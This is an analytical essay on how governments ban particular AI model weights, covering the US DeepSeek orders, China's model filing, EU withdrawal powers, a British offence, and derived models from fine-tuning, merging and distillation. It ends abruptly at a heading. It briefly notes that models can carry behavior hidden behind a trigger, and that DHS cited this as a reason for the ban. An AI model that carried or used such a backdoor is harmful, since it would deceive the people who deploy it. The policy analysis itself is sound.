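# Enforcing bans on unapproved AI model weights through the supply chain

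## How model weights travel from developer to product

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The weights and the model's architecture (the plan by which the numbers combine) are enough to run it. Some governments now bar their agencies, and sometimes their contractors, from buying, using or passing on particular models or products that contain them. The best-known American rules concern DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. But a set of weights is a file that people copy, alter, rename and build into other software, so the company that sells the finished product may be several steps away from the one that trained the model. The AI supply chain is the series of developers, model hubs, modifiers, hosts, integrators and deployers through which a model reaches its users. Whether a ban on weights can work depends a good deal on what each of these parties knows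 about the model's origin.

### Weights and what people do to them

Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion weights, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). At one byte per weight, they take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external disk.

A developer can keep such a file to itself and let customers use the model only through an interface on its own servers. Customers send in text and get text back without receiving the weights, and the developer can refuse a customer or withdraw the model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading models this way. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file instead. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains that anyone with the necessary computing power can then download the model and use it as they like. The training data and code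 may stay private, so a downloader can have all the weights without knowing what went into making them. A developer can stop publishing the weights of new models, but it cannot recall those that others have already downloaded. Alibaba unveiled the latest flagship of its Qwen series without the weights, according to *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026), but the Qwen weights it published earlier remain on other people's machines.

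A business can get the same model by either route. If it calls DeepSeek's own interface, its queries, and often the earlier conversation, go to servers in China (Fedasiuk, 2026, *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*). If it instead downloads the weights and runs them in Virginia, it doesn't have to send data to anyone else.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights for a new task by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's past support calls. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by some form of averaging, with little or no further training. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size, and although the rounding alters nearly every weight, the model usually behaves much as before. Each of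 these methods produces a derived model, which is a model made from the weights of one or more other models.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another without copying its weights, so the developer can imitate a model it reaches only through an interface. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. If the accusation is right, those companies could have trained models on Claude's outputs without having its weights.

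### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI help, made by the American company Anysphere, which SpaceX has since bought. In March 2026 Anysphere launched a Cursor-branded coding model, Composer 2, and did not mention in the announcement that the model was built on Kimi K2.5.

According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts as Fynn discovered this within hours of the launch by routing Cursor's traffic through a local proxy and reading the outgoing requests. The model name in those requests contained the string "kimi-k2p5-rl", meaning Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A Cursor executive confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that the company should have disclosed the base from the start. The previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked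 it again. The discovery therefore depended on two oversights, the unedited model name and the unblocked connection. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery, but VentureBeat's account is more detailed, and the House committees that later looked into the matter also credited an independent developer.

Moonshot did not object. It posted that it was proud Cursor had built on Kimi, and that Cursor had access through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others. The license permitted commercial use, though VentureBeat suggested that Cursor might not have met its attribution terms because it had not mentioned Kimi.

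By then Anysphere had changed the model a great deal. The Cursor Research Team chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidate models on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and it also considered running speed. The team continued the model's general training on mostly code, first in shorter passages and then in passages of up to 256,000 tokens (word fragments), and finished this phase with targeted coding tasks. It then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, which updated all the weights. It also added new layers, trained from scratch, to make the model answer faster. A check for files identical to Moonshot's would therefore find no match, even though the training started from Moonshot's weights.

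Cursor said the Kimi base accounted for roughly a quarter of the total computing that went into Composer 2, VentureBeat reported. For the successor, Composer 2.5, Cursor puts the share from its own additional training at 85 percent and says the model starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. These percentages measure effort, not how much of the finished model's ability comes from Moonshot. A company could report an ever smaller share for the base and still be unable to build the product without it.

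The table sets out the roles in the chain. One company can fill several of them, as Anysphere did.

| Role | In the Composer 2 case | What it can see of the model's origin |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trains the original weights | Moonshot AI | Everything about its own model. It learns of later uses from licensees, or by examining products |
| Model hub, which offers weights for download | Public repositories such as Hugging Face | The uploader's account and description, and the number of downloads, but not what people do with the file afterwards |
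| Modifier, which alters the weights | Anysphere | The base that it chose. If that base is itself a derived model, it has only the earlier modifier's word for the rest |
| Host, which runs the weights on its servers for others | Fireworks AI | The files it loads and the names that customers give them |
| Integrator, which builds the model into a product | Anysphere, for the Cursor program | Here, as much as the modifier. An integrator that buys a finished model sees the supplier's description |
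| Deployer, which puts the product to work | A business whose programmers use Cursor | The product's name and whatever the vendor chooses to disclose |

Anysphere knew the base from the beginning, and Fireworks, through which the license ran, was in a position to know, but their customers did not know. A buyer trying to comply with a ban on Moonshot's models in that first week would have read Cursor's announcement and taken the model to be an American company's own. VentureBeat also pointed to two motives for keeping quiet: investors valued Cursor at nearly $30 billion as an AI research company, and both government and corporate customers had begun to care about Chinese origins. A ban strengthens the second motive, giving the company that modifies a model, which knows the most about its base, more reason to hide it.

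### What the House committees found at Airbnb and DoorDash

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They had opened the inquiry in April with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. Two Republican chairmen who want the government to act against these models produced the report, and part of it is classified, but its findings about the three companies are mostly what the companies themselves said about their systems in documents, briefings and written answers.

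Airbnb openly runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, publicly praised Qwen as fast and cheap in October 2025, which drew the committees' attention. Guests using the assistant still had no way to tell which model was answering.

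DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those whose computing and serving costs had reached at least $5,000. The company said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, while most other uses could switch almost at once. The six-month estimate matters for any removal deadline, but it applies to a minority of uses whose size Constantin's account does not give.

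Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post covering roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, adds that the committees called the cases examples, not a complete list, and in those pages accused none of the companies of breaking a law. Quartz (2026) noted that summer that some government agencies had banned models such as DeepSeek's, but American companies were still free to use them. The three companies therefore had less reason to hide anything than a supplier under a ban would have, yet the committees still needed seven months and the companies' cooperation to establish which models they were running.

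### Why spending figures miss this use

A government can trace most imported technology through payments. When a telecom carrier buys a Chinese radio, the purchase leaves an invoice and a customs entry. Companies can obtain open weights without creating either record. According to Bot Mutiny's reading of the House report, Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer for the models or had a commercial agreement with one. Companies that rent computing to run the models pay a cloud provider, often an American one. Quartz reported that businesses also get Chinese open-weight models through Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The cost of Airbnb's 80,000 daily conversations would appear in its accounts as spending on American servers.

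Low prices also hide some of the paid use. CIW News' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*, from late 2025, put the price of Chinese models at under 50 cents per million tokens, compared with $3 to $15 for closed American models. A company that moved half its traffic to the cheaper model would spend only a small part of its AI budget on it, so a survey of AI budgets would understate the shift.

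Composer 2 is a partial exception because it involved a commercial license through Fireworks. Some payment record presumably exists, but Cursor's customers paid Cursor and could not have seen it. Such records may become more common because, according to the chairmen's foreword, newer licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. These records would help an investigator identify the largest users who comply with the license, but would hardly help with a firm that downloads the file without telling anyone.

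### How widely companies use Chinese open-weight models

Without sales figures, estimates of use rely on substitutes such as download counts. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees attributed 41 percent of downloads on the leading open-model repository over the preceding year to Chinese models. Fedasiuk puts downloads of the Qwen family alone at more than 700 million. But download counts are a poor measure of use. An engineer who briefly tries a model and deletes it adds as much to the count as a company that downloads one copy and serves millions of customers from it, and an automated system that downloads the same file every night adds far more than either. The totals also do not show how many of the downloaders are American.

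Fedasiuk also writes that Chinese models went from 1 percent of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025. He does not define a workload, which could be a request, a token or a project, and nobody has a view of all the world's private servers from which to count them. I would treat the number as a sign of rapid growth on whatever platform it describes. <br>

Two other measures come closer to actual use, but each covers a narrow population. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that Chinese models dominate usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, The News reported. OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to many models, so it can count real traffic, but only its own. Its count would miss Airbnb's private copies of Qwen, for example. A claim that 80 percent of American AI startups use Chinese models also spread widely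 in 2025. CIW News traced it to Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who later clarified that he meant 80 percent of the applicants that ran open models. Those applicants made up 20 to 30 percent of the total, so the figure is 16 to 24 percent of the startups that pitched to one investor, and it is about a year old.

All of this evidence points to heavy use, but none of it measures the share of products on the American market that contain Chinese weights, which is the number an enforcer would want. The three companies in the House report cannot be used to estimate that share, because the committees chose them and did not draw a sample. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian warns against the habit of treating examples as the whole landscape in American debates about Chinese AI.

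The chairmen nevertheless want the federal government to bar Chinese-developed models from its own systems and from contract work, with a narrow waiver. They would support the ban with an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what an AI product contains. They concede in the same report that tracing derived models is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. Fedasiuk thinks a general ban on adopting Chinese models would be unenforceable, since dozens of sites carry copies of the weights, and that it would cover thousands of derived models whose makers have no link to China's security services. For federal contractors, he favors a narrower ban on models that process data on servers in an adversary's jurisdiction or within its reach. His rule would probably allow Airbnb's arrangement, with Chinese weights on American servers, while the chairmen's probably would not. The chairmen's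 ban would be effective only if an agency could reliably establish where a product's weights came from after a modifier has retrained them, a host has served them under another name and a vendor has sold them as its own.

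## What makes a set of weights prohibited

Even when an agency knows exactly which weights a product contains, it must still determine whether a rule prohibits them. Governments have based such rules on three tests. An origin test considers who made the model, as the American orders against DeepSeek do. An approval test considers whether an authority has cleared the model, and China runs an approval scheme for public AI services. A content test considers what the model was built to do, and British ministers have drafted a criminal offence on this basis.

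### How the United States lists a supplier

The orders against DeepSeek rest on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security barred federal agencies from using products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and Congress then created a standing procedure for such cases, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. An interagency body, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, investigates a supplier and can recommend exclusion, which keeps its products out of government purchases, or removal, which takes them out of government systems. Three officials then decide separately whether to adopt, change or decline the recommendation: the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of War (formerly Defense) for military systems, and the Director of National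 Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

The council takes referrals from inside and outside the government and weighs both public and secret information, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). It notifies the supplier of its recommendation but does not publish it. The supplier has 30 days to respond and can argue that the council should withdraw or amend the recommendation. Once an official issues an order, the supplier has 60 days from notice to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. Because the council can use secret information, the supplier may have to respond or appeal without seeing the full case against it.

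The act isn't limited to Chinese companies. The first order, in 2025, excluded Acronis, a Swiss data-protection company, from intelligence systems. In September 2026 the appeals court also upheld an exclusion of Anthropic, an American developer, under another section of the act, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports. The orders all apply to a named supplier, so an official only has to establish whose product it is, without examining each one.

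### What the three DeepSeek orders cover

The removal clause of DHS order 2026-01 covers more than its exclusion clause. Under the exclusion clause, agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchases, including from approved-product lists and online marketplaces. Under the removal clause, they must remove those same products from existing systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

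Read literally, the two clauses let an agency buy an American vendor's chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights, then require the agency to remove it. DHS is very unlikely to have intended this. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, reported that the purchase ban also covers third-party services, and a cautious procurement officer would treat it that way. But IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) also distinguishes the two clauses, and a vendor contesting a lost sale could cite the purchase ban's narrower wording.

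The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders. The law firm Crowell & Moring compared them with the civilian order in *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) and found that the three define the covered products differently. The civilian order is the broadest because it alone restricts products developed using DeepSeek implementations. The other two appear in full in a spreadsheet on SAM.gov, the federal contracting database, with no reasons given for them.

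So under these orders, an American product built on DeepSeek's weights faces a clearer ban at the Treasury than at the Pentagon, even though military systems hold sensitive information. Congress has partly filled this gap with separate provisions for defense and intelligence, described below.

The civilian order excludes national security systems and systems for compartmented intelligence, which are the responsibility of the other two officials. It also doesn't apply to businesses and individuals in the United States, who may continue to use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

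Earlier restrictions had mostly concerned devices and staff. The Defense Information Systems Agency banned DeepSeek in January 2025, and the Commerce Department told its staff that March not to use it, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. The Navy and several states, including New York, Tennessee and Virginia, also imposed limits, and South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked access from government computers. An administrator can enforce this kind of block by barring a web address or an app, but that would not affect a copy of the weights running on an American server under another name. The removal clause now covers such copies.

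### Whether the stated reasons support that scope

Most of the reasons DHS gave are about DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek stores user data on servers in China, where the law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' infrastructure. It requires personal information to open an account and may also track users by their digital fingerprints. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that concerns about privacy and mass data collection could also apply to other Chinese models and to American ones. Prompts from officials or contractors could reach Beijing and, perhaps combined with public data, yield intelligence about Americans or government programs.

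None of this happens when an American company runs the weights on its own machines and sends nothing back. DHS had two other reasons that apply even then. It warned that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems*, 2026) and that they could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content (MeriTalk, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*).

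The research that DHS cited alongside the first warning was about DeepSeek's iPhone app. The security company NowSecure found that the app sent unencrypted data and stored data insecurely, according to The Tribune's *US orders removal of China’s DeepSeek AI over national security concerns*. Those are serious faults in an app, but an agency can't learn anything from them about a file of weights that it runs in different software.

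On the published record, the case against DeepSeek's hosted service is much stronger than the case against its weights, though DHS may have had better evidence in the unpublished recommendation. A model can also be trained to show a behavior only in response to a particular trigger, which may never come up in ordinary use. Banning the company's technology in any form has a practical advantage, because an order limited to DeepSeek's own servers would require every agency to verify where each vendor's product sends its data.

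### The gap between signing and publication

Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the civilian order on July 24, 2026, and it took effect immediately. DHS released it on October 19, and the Federal Register printed the notice the next day. CyberScoop dates Mullin's letter to June 26, but Bot Mutiny, working from the notice and its appendix, gives July 24, as does Wiley's Legal 500 alert. The Tribune, relaying The Epoch Times, reports that all three officials issued directives on October 16 and that SAM.gov shows DeepSeek's exclusion as active from that day, with no end date.

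An agency may ask to be exempt from an order, to have particular provisions waived or to get more time. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the agency must name the order and the affected product, describe the exception, justify it by mission-critical need or the national interest, and set out other steps to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, then approves or refuses the request in writing.

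Requests are due within 60 days of the order's issuance. Counted from July 24, that window closed on September 22, four weeks before publication. Bot Mutiny notes that the notice does not explain how the 60 days are counted. Agencies presumably had the order in July and could have applied in time, since Reuters describes it as a memo to them. A vendor that first learned in October that its product was affected would have been too late to urge its government customer to apply, unless DHS counts from a later date.

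The order against Acronis also took effect before it was published. It took effect on July 11, 2025, and the Director of National Intelligence published it on September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), or on September 15, according to Mondaq. Two orders are a small sample, but in both cases a supplier's products were banned for more than two months before the public could know.

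The Secretary must review the DeepSeek order within a year and annually after that. DeepSeek can ask for the order to be withdrawn or challenge it in court. It could fix its app and perhaps move its customers' data, but it can't easily stop being subject to Chinese law, and most of the published case against it is based on that. Better engineering does little to get a supplier off the list when the test is its origin.

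### Other lists, and the proposal to cover every Chinese model

DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer in the civilian order. In a September 2026 advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. DHS did not cite the advisory in the order. Because the order omits the other five companies, a civilian agency could replace a DeepSeek model with Alibaba's Qwen without breaching it.

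Congress had already set a somewhat broader rule for the military. Section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to exclude and remove "covered AI" from its systems. The term includes models from DeepSeek, High-Flyer (the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek), and certain other developers tied to China and other adversary countries. The intelligence provisions passed that month separately restrict DeepSeek on intelligence systems.

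Alibaba is also on another Pentagon list, the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, which the department publishes under a 2021 law. The list covers companies that Chinese military or security bodies own, control or work through, as well as contributors to what the law calls military-civil fusion. On June 8, 2026, the department added 65 entities, including Alibaba and Baidu, and a ban on buying goods and services from listed companies took effect less than a month later, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). The department removed ten companies at the same time, several connected with the oil producer CNOOC and the shipping group COSCO, so a listing need not be permanent.

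In June 2027, the statutory purchasing ban widens from buying directly from a listed company to buying other sellers' products that include its goods or services. The statute makes an exception for components, which Congress wrote with manufactured parts in mind, but a contractor offering a program that includes Qwen could argue that the model's weights are a component too.

A bill introduced in June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would replace this patchwork for federal agencies. The Federal Acquisition Security Council would compile and publish a list of AI made by companies from adversary countries, and agencies would have to exclude everything on it, with limited exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. A developer could have its model removed from the list by proving that it did not come from such a company. The two House chairmen whose November 2026 report examined Airbnb,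 DoorDash and Cursor want the government to bar all Chinese-developed models. Their request shows that civilian agencies still had no such general rule at that point.

A general ban on Chinese models would stop an agency from swapping one for another. It would also require deciding whether a company is Chinese, which can be hard. A startup may have founders from Beijing, a head office in Singapore, American investors and engineers in all three countries. Without a published list of names, each purchasing officer would have to decide such a case, instead of officials deciding it once for everyone.

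### Approval in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, govern services offered to the public on the mainland. They do not apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The provider applies to the regulator's provincial office, which forwards the filing to the national office.

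China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the detailed requirements in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. It lists 31 categories of risk, from subversion of state power to discrimination and infringement of trade secrets, and sets pass marks for the model's answers. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer, so a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

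The document also required providers that build on another company's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. This works as an allowlist, so any model that has not been filed is prohibited. A California developer's model is excluded whether the developer never applied or applied and failed, and the regulator does not need to find any fault with the model. A Chinese company that built a public chatbot on an unfiled American model would not meet the requirement even if the chatbot answered every test question correctly.

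Filing also makes it easier to identify the model behind a product. The regulator had recorded 346 filed services by the end of March 2025. An application that calls a filed model goes through a lighter local registration, and the regulator has told providers to display the model's name and filing number in the product. A customer in Shanghai can therefore see which model the provider says it uses, whereas Cursor's customers had to learn which model they were using from an intercepted network request. However, a provider could display one model's number while running another.

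The regulator has mostly enforced the rules through campaigns. In June 2025 it announced that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and other AI products. The campaign targeted generative services offered without filing or registration, but the total also includes tools for cloning voices and faces without consent, so it doesn't show how many providers were caught using an unfiled base model. Catching a provider that hid its base model would be much stronger evidence that the rule works than catching one that never applied.

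### Withdrawal in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act, a developer does not need the European Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model, but it must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. The Commission can intervene after release, and its enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk (broadly, a large-scale danger from the most capable models), or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

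The evidence can come from documents that the Commission demands, a warning by its scientific panel, or its own evaluation of the model. Before requesting measures, the Commission can offer the provider a structured dialogue, and the provider can settle the matter with binding commitments. A model's country of origin does not count against it, so a Chinese developer that meets its duties is treated the same as a French one.

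The power to recall open weights is limited because it does not reach copies that others have already downloaded. National authorities can order the seller of a finished AI product to withdraw it, which is likely to achieve more once the weights have spread.

Some developers try to avoid EU rules through their licenses. Tencent, for instance, has published weights of its Hunyuan models under terms that do not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Under its July 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market but another company builds the model into a system and sells the system there, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

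The seller then inherits duties it may be unable to perform, because it would have to summarize training data it has never seen and document a training process it did not run. The Commission has not banned the model, but a careful company would probably avoid it, and the license would give it another reason to.

### Content: the British offence

In February 2025, the British government put an offence into its Crime and Policing Bill that applies regardless of a model's origin or approval. The bill as introduced made it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator for child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers any thing made or adapted to create such images or help create them, including a program or information in electronic form, so a file of weights can qualify. The offence is the closest thing in these countries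 to an outright ban on possessing a model, because it applies even to a private person who has never sold or run the file.

The words "made or adapted" keep the offence narrow. Many general image models could produce illegal pictures if someone removed their safeguards, so a definition based on capability would have criminalised everyone who had downloaded one. Offenders commonly start from such a model and train an adapter, a small file of changes that loads on top of the original weights. The offence would cover the adapter but not the base model on the same disk. Someone who used the unaltered base model to make abuse images would be guilty under older law for the images, but not under this offence for the model.

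No agency keeps a list of prohibited weights. Police and prosecutors must prove in court, beyond reasonable doubt, what someone made the file for. The training pictures would be the best evidence. Without them, prosecutors could rely on the file's description, where it was offered, messages about it and the images it produces. Renaming the file or changing its hash (a short code computed from its contents) does not change the offence, but it makes the file harder to find.

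A ban this strict also hinders people trying to prevent the harm. Making an abuse image is illegal even as a test, so developers could not safely check whether their own models would produce one. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let it authorize AI companies and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run such tests. Even under this ban, the weights alone do not determine whether possession is a crime, because the exception depends on who holds the model and why.

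### One model under the three tests

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a license that allows almost any use. Suppose an American company hosts an unmodified copy in Virginia and sends no data to China. The table lists different users of the same weights.

| User | Test that applies | Result for the unmodified weights |
|---|---|---|
| The US Treasury, through a vendor's product | Origin | Must go, unless DHS grants an exception |
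| An American retailer with no federal contracts | None of the three | Lawful |
| A company in Shanghai with a public chatbot | Approval | Open to it, since DeepSeek has filed its model, though the company must still file or register its own service |
| A software company selling in Germany | Approval, in the EU's after-the-fact form | Lawful unless the Commission or a national authority intervenes |
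| A private person in England | Content | Lawful, because nobody made or adapted the model for abuse images |

The server's location doesn't change the Treasury's row, although it resolves most of the department's published concerns about data. If the vendor switched to Qwen, the civilian order would no longer apply, but a Pentagon customer would have to consider Alibaba's place on the military-companies list. If the vendor switched to an American model whose developer had never filed in China, the Treasury could keep the product, but the company in Shanghai could no longer rely on the model's approval.

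## When a derived model still counts as the prohibited one

The civilian order against DeepSeek directs agencies to remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". In ordinary English, that description could cover an American vendor that runs DeepSeek's weights, trains new weights from them, trains another model on DeepSeek's answers, or employs a programmer who once asked DeepSeek to fix a bug. The programmer's employer may have no DeepSeek model in its product.

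### What "developed using" can mean

Press accounts of the phrase differ. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* describes the order as covering applications that incorporate DeepSeek models, so a vendor would comply once its product stopped running one. ExecutiveGov writes of "DeepSeek-based third-party tools", which would also include a model trained from DeepSeek's weights. Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026) describes the removal duty as covering services "using" the model and the purchase ban as covering services "developed using DeepSeek". Read literally, the order's wording could cover any product whose makers relied on DeepSeek at any stage.

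Bot Mutiny quotes the order at length but does not define "implementation". In software, the word usually means a working version of a design, such as a copy of a model running on a server. DHS probably chose it to include copies hosted by other companies, since the order separately discusses accounts on DeepSeek's own servers. That explains "implementations" but does little to limit "developed using", since DHS could have written "containing" if it had wanted to cover only products with DeepSeek's model inside.

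An order under the act can cover information technology, telecommunications, and other hardware, software and services that include "embedded or incidental information technology", according to a March alert by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) on the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. Because "include" refers to what is in a product, a vendor could argue that the definition doesn't cover DeepSeek's help with a few lines of code. But an ordinary program is itself information technology, and DHS could answer that the definition describes the kinds of goods it may ban without limiting its reasons for banning them.

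Contractors can't leave it to the courts to decide whether a derived model counts as the prohibited one, because their customers ask them to sign statements about it. When the Anthropic ban led to such requests, Mayer Brown (2026) advised contractors in July to read each one line by line before certifying anything. A contractor could honestly certify that its product runs no DeepSeek model but be unable to certify that nobody used DeepSeek in making it.

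### Eight products, from an exact copy to borrowed code

If an American vendor runs its product on its own servers, the concern about data reaching China does not apply while the product is in use. The table shows how much DHS's other two reasons, hidden flaws and skewed or harmful content, still apply as the product differs more from DeepSeek's original file.

| Product | What it carries over from DeepSeek | Reasons that still apply |
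|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Every weight | Hidden flaws and skewed content, in full |
| Quantized copy | Every weight, rounded | Very probably both, since rounding does not aim to remove either |
| Light fine-tune | Every weight with small changes, or the original file plus an adapter | Both, except where the new training happened to correct them |
| Heavily retrained model | The starting point and usually the architecture | Both, to an unknown degree |
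| Merge of two models | A share of every weight | Both, more so if each parent comes from DeepSeek |
| Distilled model | No weights, but patterns in DeepSeek's answers | Skewed content, and hidden flaws less often |
| Model trained on data that DeepSeek filtered | Only DeepSeek's choice of examples | Little, unless someone chose the examples to pass on a bias |
| Ordinary software that DeepSeek helped to write | Lines of code | Bugs, which a reviewer can look for |

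Light fine-tuning often leaves the original weights untouched. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the modifier freezes each matrix of original weights, W₀, and trains a small correction to go with it, so the model computes with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are thin matrices whose shared narrow dimension, r, is the rank of the adapter, and α scales the correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4 percent of the number in the full matrix. The vendor could truthfully say that it had trained the model on its own data, even though it still had all of DeepSeek's weights on its disk.

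Merging two models built on the same base also preserves that base. If both started from the DeepSeek weights W₀ and acquired changes D₁ and D₂, their average is W₀ + (D₁ + D₂)/2, which keeps all of W₀ and halves each set of changes. If only one parent comes from DeepSeek, each weight in the average is half that parent's value plus half the other's, though plain averaging seldom works unless the two models share an ancestor.

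Heavy retraining is harder to judge. Cursor's training on code changed all of Kimi K2.5's weights, but it may have had little effect on how the model answers questions about Taiwan, the kind of content an agency might worry about.

A distilled model contains none of the weights of DeepSeek's model, but it can reproduce that model's answers. If DeepSeek's model gives the Chinese government's account of a political event and the vendor trains on that answer, the distilled model will probably give the same account. An agency can check for this by prompting the distilled model about the event. If the developer uses DeepSeek's model only to filter data, for example by having it score a million web pages and keeping the best tenth, the new model isn't trained on any text that DeepSeek's model generated.

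The case for a ban is weakest when DeepSeek only helped with programming. A reviewer can read and test the code without knowing who or what wrote it, and the finished program has no contact with DeepSeek. The remaining risk is that the programmer may have pasted confidential government code into DeepSeek's own app during development, and removing the finished program would not get that code back.

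### Weights, behavior, computing or control

An agency could decide which models in this series are prohibited by asking whether each one's training started from the banned weights. That question has a yes-or-no answer, and evidence of it often survives fine-tuning. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) could still detect the order of a base model's training data in all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions.

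The drawback is that if a company retrained a DeepSeek model for years, the result would still count as a descendant, however little of the original behavior was left. Tracing the weights can also lead to a company other than the model's developer. DeepSeek has published smaller models that it made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on answers from its own R1. Their weights descend from Meta's and Alibaba's, but the order covers them anyway because they are DeepSeek products.

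Shared behavior is a poor guide to a model's origin, though it may seem closer to what an agency cares about. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. A rule based on resemblance could therefore ban a model unrelated to DeepSeek and allow one built from DeepSeek's weights.

Under an indicative threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Cursor estimates that the Kimi base took a quarter of Composer 2's total computing. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's training of the base, or about nine times the European threshold.

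However, the Commission's figure wouldn't work well for deciding when a modified model is exempt from a ban. It determines who must do the paperwork, and the modifier's duties cover only the modification. The Commission did not claim that the original developer's influence disappears once someone else has used a third as much compute. If an American order used the same figure, a vendor could exempt a DeepSeek model by training it for long enough on any material, including material that left a hidden flaw in place.

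Another test is whether the original developer controls the model. DeepSeek controls its own service but not a copy of its model in Virginia. Fedasiuk's narrower ban follows this logic and directly addresses the best-supported part of the case against DeepSeek. It would miss any behavior that the developer built into the weights before release, because such behavior needs no further contact with China. Whether an agency also needs a rule covering models that others derive from those weights depends on how likely the behavior is to survive in them.

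### The argument that risk follows descent

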